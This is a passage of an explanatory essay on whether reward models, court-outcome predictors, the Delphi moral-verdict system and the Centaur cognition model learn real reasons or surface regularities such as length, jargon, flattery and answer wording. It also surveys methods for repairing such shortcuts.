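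Whether confident wording or agreement with the user is a good reason to choose an answer also depends on what the person wants. Choosing a confident false answer, or one that endorses a false belief, is a mistake for someone who wants the truth, but someone who asked for encouragement may have good reason to choose the supportive answer. The evidence Wu reviews doesn't establish how strongly these features affect raters. It includes research in which small changes in wording or display shifted raters' choices, and an analysis of how training can amplify flattery if the labels already favor it. Wu's worker who praised the false answer about Lucifer was wrong to trust it, but one case can't show that raters generally favor confidence.

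Raters can agree and still be wrong, and a mistake they all share makes the labels look reliable. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Many data sets also don't show how divided the raters were. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public collections either use one rater per pair or combine several raters' choices into a single label, so a narrow majority can look the same as a unanimous choice.

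### The judge, the sample or the model

Suppose a model of tribunal rulings gives workers a lower chance of winning when they have no lawyer. Having a lawyer is not a legal reason to win, so the model has picked up a surface regularity. The judges may take unrepresented workers less seriously. Or the judges may be even-handed, but lawyers accept mostly strong cases, so the workers without lawyers tend to have weaker ones. It is also possible that neither is true and the association arose in the model. Researchers could find out by giving judges identical case files that differ only in whether the worker has a lawyer, and by checking the records for a correlation:

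| Source of the regularity | Do judges' verdicts change with the lawyer? | Do verdicts in the records correlate with having a lawyer? |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | yes | usually |
| The sampling of cases | no | yes |
| The model alone | no | no |

Spamann and Klöhn's experiment was of this type, so it is better evidence about judges than any model fitted to past rulings. Records alone can mislead. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which vulnerable asylum claimants, such as minors, came disproportionately before judges who rarely granted asylum. A model trained without the judges' identities could learn to count being a minor against a claim, even if no judge did so. The clearest example of an association that comes from the model alone is in the reward models of Christian, Thompson and colleagues, which learned from identical labels but differed in how they scored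 "freedom" and "love".

How to correct a model's bias depends on where the bias came from. If the judges themselves are biased, labeling new cases with the same judges will not remove it. If the problem is which cases were sampled, a different selection can correct it. If the labels never contained the bias, a different starting model or training method may correct it. These sources can also combine, as when raters slightly prefer long answers and a reward model exaggerates that preference.

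## What do reward models learn from preference labels?

Researchers can test whether a reward model exaggerates its raters' habits by comparing its choices with people's on the same pairs of answers. By 2024, several teams had found that reward models favor long answers and answers that agree with the user, but most had studied one habit at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

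The researchers took answers written by the language model GPT-4o and had it rewrite each one with more of one feature. In their example for jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", with more in the same style. Comparing this version with the original would be misleading, because a language model also makes unrequested changes when it rewrites a text. It might smooth the phrasing or correct a slip, and a reward model could respond to that instead of the jargon. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the jargon version again in everyday language, and compared the two rewrites. Both contain side effects of rewriting, so these should roughly cancel out and leave jargon as the main difference.

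The paper uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The paper compares this with how often people chose that version, rather than with 50%, because people may have good reason to like a feature such as lists. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If people and a model each chose the longer answer in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, the model's skew would match people's and its miscalibration would be 100%.

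The team tested four open reward models on 100 pairs for each feature. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the Skywork preference labels. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

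The reward models and people both chose the version with a list about nine times out of ten, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. People chose the flattering version in about half of pairs, and the reward models chose it about as often. Three general-purpose language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

The human choices are less reliable for some features than for others. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and it averages 85.7% for vagueness but 71.9% for length. These averages imply that all three raters agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs with a clear winner but only about 16% of the length pairs, so many of the length results depended on one person's vote. The evidence on vagueness is firmer in this respect, but the raters were the researchers themselves because the questions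 required expert knowledge. With 100 pairs per feature, chance can also move a percentage by up to ten points in either direction.

### Do reward models amplify a mild leaning?

On the rewritten pairs, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the features (−0.12 on average), while the reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the model's preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify mild leanings in the labels into much stronger preferences.

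Moya, Semendinger and colleagues showed with equations that such leanings can affect a model. The preference for lists best fits the idea of amplification, since the models chose lists in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, compared with 65.5% in the labels. But people chose lists in those rewritten pairs about as often as the models did, so the models' stronger preference was not a mistake by human standards.

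Jargon fits this pattern less well. The models chose it in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, below the 54.4% in the labels. People chose jargon about half the time when the answers also differed in other ways, but only a fifth of the time when jargon was the main difference. In ordinary answers, technical terms may accompany real expertise. The models seem to have learned to favor the terms themselves, even where they added nothing.

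Length, vagueness and flattery had about the same correlations with people's choices in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs. A bias in the labels therefore can't easily explain why the models favored long and vague answers. The preference may come from the underlying language models, as the differing scores for "freedom" and "love" did, or from another feature that accompanies vagueness. The paper's example of a vague answer covers eight labeled topics, much like a list, and these models strongly favored lists.

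Some of the leaning in the labels may also come from other models rather than people. The paper describes the labels as human choices, but Skywork pools several data sets, and models could have produced some of the labels.

### Finding features nobody named in advance

Rewriting experiments can test only the features that researchers thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference data sets without naming any features first. They converted both answers in each pair into lists of numbers representing their content, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that must reconstruct its input from a few active features out of a larger set, here about 4 out of 32, so each feature tends to capture one recognizable difference.

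A language model then described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. The team kept only the descriptions that held up on other pairs, and estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in length stayed the same. The table shows a few of the results, in percentage points:

| Source of the preferences | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen |
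|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

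LMArena users and Anthropic's raters apparently applied different standards to harmful requests, so a reward model trained on both would receive conflicting labels. Developers often mix such data sets. The uncertainty result shows another way for a model to learn the wrong thing. Raters may have wanted a helpful answer when possible, but a model could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is justified.

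The result on sustainability illustrates the difference between a reason and a surface regularity. The raters probably weren't hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% of them identified as politically center or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. The raters seem to have rejected these answers because they were irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalize the topic of sustainability itself. It might then give a low score to a good answer about packaging waste, even when the question asked about it.

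These features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. In a data set where raters had explained their choices, a language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues caution that the features correlate with the choices but may not have caused them. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness may dominate the choice, so their results provide little evidence about how strongly people reward it.

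*Inverse Constitutional AI* describes a more direct way to summarize a data set, which uses a language model to search for a short list of written principles that best reproduces the labels. Movva and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. The written principles missed the preference against refusals on LMArena, which their method found.

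### Looking inside a trained reward model

Analyses of labels show what a model could learn from them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined what ten trained reward models had learned. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some vocabularies had about 256,000 entries.

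Words with positive meanings generally scored higher when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and negative words did when it asked for the worst, so the scores depended on the question as well as on how pleasant a word was. But common words also tended to score higher than their emotional meaning would predict, even though being common in English doesn't make a word a better answer. This effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

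Two models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, again split between "love" and "freedom", but both ranked words for some minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training. A model that penalizes the words instead of the hostility around them has learned a surface regularity that could cause harm. These scores are for one-word answers, which are unusual, and may not carry over to full replies.

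Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that makes the parts of each score easier to inspect. A sparse autoencoder turns activations from the middle of a language model into features z₁, z₂ and so on, most of which are zero for any given answer. Training on preference labels gives each feature a weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

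r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Features that the researchers labeled "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" received positive weights, while those labeled as harmful advice and offensive language received negative ones. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely changed. This shows that the score depends on the feature, which a probe's success does not show.

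It is less certain what each feature detects. The passages that activated the "ethical considerations" feature include the stock closing phrase "feel free to ask", and those that activated the "calculations and programming" feature include a final answer in a box. A feature that responds to the box would reward a boxed answer whether or not the calculation was right.

The results in *SparseRM* (2025) are similarly ambiguous. It selected the ten most prominent features for predicting preferences on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and reports that four concern whether a statement is correct. The descriptions include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". These features may help the model recognize false answers, but they may partly detect the language of denial, because truthful answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something.

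Developers can also add features by hand. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, performance rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84. Under most rating instructions, relevance and toxicity are legitimate grounds for judging an answer but length usually is not, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the models relied more on reasons.

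### How much do correctness and style count?

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, pairs good answers with subtly flawed ones and varies how elaborate each answer is. The better answer is more elaborate than the flawed one in easy comparisons, equally elaborate in normal ones, and less elaborate in hard ones. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, report RM-Bench results for several reward models. The first three result columns below give the percentage of comparisons each model got right, where guessing would score 50%. The last two are rough estimates of how much substance and style count:

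| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

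The estimates use the logarithm of the odds of being right, as in the earlier example of combining evidence about a hearing. Suppose substance contributes q and style contributes s. In easy comparisons their effects add, so the log-odds are q + s. In hard ones they oppose each other, so the log-odds are q − s. For the first model, the log-odds are 2.35 and −0.35, which gives q = 1.00 and s = 1.35. When the styles match, q alone predicts that the model will be right 73.1% of the time, close to the actual 74.4%. The calculation is crude, because some comparisons are harder than others for reasons unrelated to style.

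All five models respond to substance, since they choose the better answer in 69% to 77% of comparisons where the styles match. But in three of them, style cancels or outweighs substance when the two conflict. The model least affected by style also responds least to substance, so a small gap between easy and hard results doesn't mean a reward model is good.

Performance also depends on the subject. The five models score between 80% and 96% on RM-Bench's safety questions, but only between 53% and 63% on programming. A faulty program can look almost the same as a working one, so a reward model that doesn't check how the code runs has little basis for telling them apart.

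On RewardBench 2, another test, a model usually has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. In results that Zhang, Shi and colleagues compiled in 2025, a reward model with 70 billion weights scored 80.8% on factual accuracy and 67.8% on mathematics. A preference for long or well-formatted answers would be hard pressed to explain those scores alone. The model scored only 36.9% on following precise instructions. These results are for open models, and companies' newer reward models, or models that write a critique before scoring, may do better.

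### Repairing the shortcuts

Several methods reduce a reward model's reliance on surface features. They differ in what people have to specify and in the problems they leave:

| Repair | What people must specify | Improvement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add pairs that penalize a feature | each feature | disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | more disagreement on lists and flattery |
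| Penalize correlation with a feature | each feature and a way to measure it | correlations with length, tone and flattery fell to near zero | 46.9% right on hard RM-Bench comparisons |
| Give less weight to pairs that depend on style | types of stylistic edit | hard RM-Bench scores rose from 41.3% to 50.0% and from 49.8% to 54.4% | about half of hard comparisons still wrong |
| Reverse labels linked to an unwanted feature | which discovered features are unwanted | safety accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% | more than half of safety questions still wrong |

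In the first repair, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with extra ordinary examples, reduced disagreement by about 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. The three-point drop for length could be due to chance. Overall scores on RewardBench, an earlier general test, barely changed.

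The feature appears only in the losing answer of each new pair, so the model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. This may explain why disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, though chance could also explain the increases. The models had not favored either feature more than people did, so there was no excess to correct. Training on tied pairs instead aims to make the model ignore the feature.

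Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose the second repair. Their method measures length and vocabulary directly and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as flattery on a scale from 0 to 10. For a pair in which the preferred answer leads by Δ, the training penalty is

−ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − λ₁K)))] + λ₂R

K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar surface features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The model therefore needs a larger lead on pairs that those features can't explain. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each feature across a batch of answers. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. K has little effect. Even at 0.1, the largest λ₁ the researchers used, the first correction from a perfectly matched pair would be only 5% larger than from a completely different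 one.

The repaired model averaged 71.0% on RM-Bench, slightly above the 70.1% of the best earlier model in the comparison. It did poorly on the hard comparisons, which shows that style still influenced its scores even though they had almost no correlation with the measured features. The researchers' list of features omits formatting, which is part of RM-Bench's richer style. The list does include helpfulness, which is usually a proper reason to prefer an answer. If the penalty applies to helpfulness in the same way as to the other features, it discourages the model from learning something it should learn.

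DynaCF, the third repair, uses rules to make plainer versions of the preferred answer, such as by removing headings, repeated sentences or confident phrases. It then measures how much the answer's scoring lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in training. If the plainer version scores below the rejected answer, the sensitivity is higher still, but no pair's weight falls below 0.1.

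People choose the types of edit in advance, and the method identifies during training which pairs depend on them. The timing matters because the model comes to rely on style as it trains. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on hard comparisons, below the 41.3% it scored with ordinary training. With the full method, the rough estimate for substance rises in both models, to 1.16 in the smaller and 1.21 in the larger. The estimates for style become 1.16 and 1.03, respectively.

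Liu and colleagues also tried using the plainer answers as additional training pairs. This lowered the average score across three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4, depending on the weight given to the extra pairs, possibly because the rules sometimes remove useful content. Training on a damaged answer teaches the model something false, whereas using it as a test only reduces the weight of one pair.

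The fourth repair starts with features that Movva and colleagues' method discovers, so nobody has to suspect them beforehand. The team reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature for refusing harmful requests was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its performance on other types of question did not fall detectably. People still have to decide which discovered features are unwanted, and reversing labels is not always the right correction. For example, the raters had good reason to reject irrelevant talk of sustainability, so reversing their labels would teach a model to reward it. Adding questions for which sustainability matters would be more useful.

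## Do models of moral verdicts and everyday choices respond to what matters in the question?

The person who describes a court case usually already knows the result, so hindsight may explain much of a model's success at predicting it. Researchers have also trained models on people's verdicts about everyday conduct and on their choices in psychology experiments. In those studies, the question is usually written before anyone answers it, so if a model ignores what matters in the question, the reason must be something other than hindsight.

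### Training on the crowd's verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi output a short verdict, such as "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had trained a language model on 1.7 million verdicts, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the US (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Three other crowdworkers rated each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 held-out examples, and the majority found 92.8% of the answers plausible. GPT-4 scored 79.5%. On a separate automatic score, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, so it probably owed much of its success to pretraining or to easy test cases.

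Delphi responded to relevant changes. It output "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added context of this kind. The context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift matched in 74.5% of cases.

Delphi handled other changes badly. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called "becoming a robot" "bad" but "becoming a cyborg" "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. These verdicts move in a sensible direction as the amount rises, but the threshold is absurdly high. Bench-Capon's network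 had similarly learned that age mattered but granted a pensioners' benefit to women of 45.

A larger test combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But the edit can also change the meaning, because someone could read the first version as a claim about how the world treats poor people.

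Delphi's training data also have a problem similar to the one with court judgments. About 1.5 million examples come from a collection of rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The researchers used the action in each rule as the input and the judgment as the label, so whoever worded the action already had a verdict in mind. Common phrases in the data include "take advantage of people" and "force your habits onto others", which express disapproval. A model could do well on held-out examples by detecting such loaded wording. The bear example is better evidence because "to save a child" and "to please a child" give different reasons for the killing, and neither phrase condemns it.

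### Is the average verdict a moral standard?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, raise objections that would apply even if Delphi predicted people's verdicts perfectly. They recall a contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to an ox's weight. Averaging worked because anyone could check the weight. Moral verdicts can't be checked this way, and their average often reflects the majority view or the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. Societies revise such views through debate and dissent, which a model of current verdicts leaves out. Talat and colleagues also argue that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend.

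Jiang and colleagues accept part of this in the journal version of the Delphi paper. They say that Delphi describes particular people's judgments, which the researchers do not necessarily endorse, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They follow a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns, and the researchers tried two corrections. Training Delphi on new verdicts about 78,131 queries from the public website cut the disagreements about rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Combining it with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", improved its accuracy on deliberately difficult queries by 3.7% but reduced it on ordinary ones by 2.0%.

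Making these corrections means accepting that the average verdict needs a check from outside the data. The claim that Delphi is purely descriptive is also hard to maintain for some of its uses. In one experiment, the researchers used it to choose the more morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, which made the crowd's verdicts the standard for what the program should write.

The critics' complaint that Delphi's labels mix different kinds of norms bears more directly on whether it learned reasons. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is advice about health. Its verdict on drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included many kinds of norms, citing psychologists who doubt that moral and conventional norms can be cleanly separated. But whether a consideration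 counts as a reason depends on the standard being applied. A soy allergy is a good health reason to avoid soy milk, but no reason to call the drinker immoral. Delphi's labels do not record which standard each person was applying.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model on choices instead of verdicts. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, wrote out each session as text, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on that text. The resulting model, Centaur, takes an experiment's instructions and a record of what a participant has seen and chosen so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

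The researchers scored Centaur's predictions with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models, so lower is better. On participants kept out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, for the choice a participant actually made.

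Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. In one, which replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialized model scored 0.61 (lower is better). In another, which had three options where similar training experiments had two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialized model scored 0.98. On logic questions based on the US law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92. But if those questions had five options, as the real test does, giving every option equal odds would score 1.61, so Centaur's improvement over Llama is weak evidence that it could predict people's logical reasoning.

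A participant's earlier choices can reveal a lot about the next one. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knew only this habit would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

which is better than the specialized models' average of 0.56. The habit may also survive a change from spaceships to magic carpets, so success with a new story doesn't show that a model has understood the task.

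Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depended on such patterns. They took the four tasks on which it matched people best and altered the input in three ways:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialized models |
|---|---|
| The record of the session, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The same record, with an instruction always to output "J" | 4 of 4 |
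| Only the participant's earlier choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. The last row is their best evidence, because there the model saw only the sequence of choices, without the instructions or the record of events. The other two rows are weaker evidence. In one task, participants decided whether to plant trees, and a person could work out most of the task from the record, which described each tree and the points participants earned or missed. The instruction to output "J" also conflicts with Centaur's purpose, which is to predict what participants do. If the record shows a participant pressing other keys as well, a good forecaster should expect the participant to keep doing so.

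Centaur did significantly better with the original input than with any of the altered versions, so it did use the information that Liu and Ding removed. One outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thinks the critique does "shift the burden of proof" but does not refute the broader research program. Other critics point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and produces superhuman reaction times (O'Grady, 2025). A model can predict people's choices well in many experiments without sharing the limits that shape those choices.

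Repeating a choice is an unusual surface regularity because it may partly drive people's behavior, so a model meant to predict that behavior should include it. But having made a choice before isn't a reason to repeat it in a task that rewards planting the right trees. A more informative test would change which trees earn points and check whether Centaur's predictions shift as people's choices do.

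### Answers that depend on "yes" and "no"

People ask general chatbots for moral verdicts, although the chatbots are not trained specifically to reproduce them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Rewording a question can reverse what "no" means. For example, someone who approves of helping a terminally ill patient die should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, all the models in the second study except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" even when the question was reversed in this way. The 490 human participants did not have this tendency, so the models are unlikely to have picked it up from ordinary moral judgments.

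Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these effects in ten newer models, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each question asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, with either "yes" or "no" printed first. When "yes" was printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without a reasoning step, was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an action if endorsing it required "yes" than if it required "no". Huang's figures imply a gap of 49 points when "no" was printed first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the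 effect of the word itself, and the other 21 points of the larger gap come from the order.

Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B. This made it possible to measure whether a model leans toward affirming whatever the question proposes, apart from any attraction to the word "yes". The table gives the results in percentage points, where negative numbers mean a pull toward "no" or toward the option printed last:

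| Model | Total gap, "yes" printed first | Effect of the word | Effect of the order | Lean toward affirming, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −91 | −70 | −21 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 | −40 | −33 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −8 | −3 | −5 | +42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna's total gap was close to zero, so a simple check that reversed the question would miss its strong lean toward affirming. Reasoning before answering reduced some of these effects. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's total gap by 70 points, and Luna's lean toward affirming fell from 42 to 22 points as reasoning effort increased. But Huang did not find that newer models consistently showed smaller effects than older ones.

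When Huang also had these models rate each course of action separately on numerical scales, the ratings were fairly consistent, even though the wording and direction of the scales varied. The wording of the yes/no questions had the most effect where a model rated the two courses about equally, and little where it clearly favored one. One would expect this if the wording shifts a judgment by a fixed amount and the judgment also depends on the content of the dilemma. Decisions that models stated in their own words also agreed well with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87), so developers can avoid much of the problem by not forcing a one-word answer.

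### Giving the right answer for the right considerations

Consistency across wordings doesn't show that a model relies on the right considerations, because the model could rely on the same irrelevant detail every time. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call for tests of moral competence as well as moral performance, which most existing tests measure. Competence requires outputs "based on morally relevant considerations". Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also object that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

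Joshua May, one of the philosophers behind the roadmap, explained its proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). Models' training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so testers need new dilemmas in which the familiar answer is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

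The most direct test changes the details of a scenario, as in the counterfactual pairs used on reward models. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should depend on the purpose of the lie but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Huang's experiments varied the form of the question but not the story, so they cover the second of these proposals but not this one.

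Choosing the details requires agreement about which ones matter, and people in different cultures may disagree. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort. Courts at least have statutes and precedents to settle some of these disagreements. A model could respond to a family obligation correctly by one society's standards and still fail a test written in another.

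*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six leading language models can find the relevant details for themselves, and compared them with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the usual short dilemmas, but worse on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant ones. Whoever writes a standard dilemma has already left out most of what doesn't matter, much as the trade-secret experiments gave models a list of legal factors instead of a case file.

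General ability may not close this gap. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2026) graded models' reasoning about moral problems, not only their verdicts, and found that scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict how well the models did.

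## If the predictions are right, why should the reasons matter?

Many people who want to know how a court will rule don't need its reasons. Suppose the van driver's claim is worth £10,000 if he wins, each side would spend £2,000 litigating it, and a model puts his chance of winning at 60%. On average, litigating would cost the firm 0.6 × £10,000 + £2,000 = £8,000 and bring the driver 0.6 × £10,000 − £2,000 = £4,000. Any settlement between those figures leaves both sides better off. The calculation works if workers win about 60% of the cases that get this estimate, whether the model relies on hearings or on phrases.

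### Law as prophecy

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), based a theory of law on the point of view of a lawyer's client. He imagined a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he only wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

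The argument is stronger if judges' stated reasons are incomplete. Holmes thought that a judgment's logical form often conceals an unconscious choice between competing policies. A client facing judges like those in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment would get a more accurate prediction from a model that includes the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics than from one that uses only the law.

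But Holmes did not accept every correlation as a basis for prediction. He observed that a lawyer doesn't mention that a client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court would act the same way whatever the client wore. This reasoning is close to the test with counterfactual pairs. Holmes also wanted more than prediction from the people who make and apply the law. He called it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that it dates from the time of Henry IV.

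### Where a forecast is not enough

In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) argue that predictive models treat a judge as a box that turns inputs into outputs, so that "persuasion is passé". They mainly criticize the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues, who suggested that the European Court of Human Rights could use such a model to decide which applications to handle first.

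In that study, the topic that best predicted rulings on private and family life included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that a court using the model might put cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters. Each applicant has a right to a hearing on the merits, and a resemblance to the wording of past cases isn't evidence of those merits. People can also question a judge's explanation and criticize a judge who discriminates, which is harder to do with an opaque model.

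Another of their objections, that the study's accuracy could be a coincidence, is weaker. They compare it to the way divorce rates in Maine once tracked margarine consumption, and suggest that enough data about judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons could predict rulings equally well. But such coincidences usually disappear on cases kept out of training, and Aletras and colleagues measured accuracy on such cases. The objection to using the model to rank applications still holds, because even a reliable correlation between sons and successful claims would not justify making daughters wait.

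The two arguments mostly apply to different uses:

| Use of the model | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Pricing a settlement or setting money aside for claims | Accurate odds |
| Preparing an argument | Considerations the judge will accept |
| Choosing which cases a court hears first | Grounds the court can defend to those who wait |
| Deciding a case | Reasons for the decision |

Holmes's argument applies to the first use. It can't apply to the last, because judges can't decide a case by predicting what they themselves will decide. A lawyer's choice of clients falls in between. One lawyer who turns down a claim with poor odds has little effect on the law. But if most lawyers follow the same model, claims that judges have wrongly disfavored may stop reaching the courts, giving judges fewer chances to correct the mistake. Pasquale and Cashwell therefore describe prediction as a possible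 "engine of influence" on the legal system.

Even a user who only wants to know the likely outcome needs the predictions to stay accurate. A model that relies on surface regularities can become less accurate when the law or the mix of cases changes, when people start tailoring their writing to the model, or when another system learns to get high scores from it.

### When the law or the cases change

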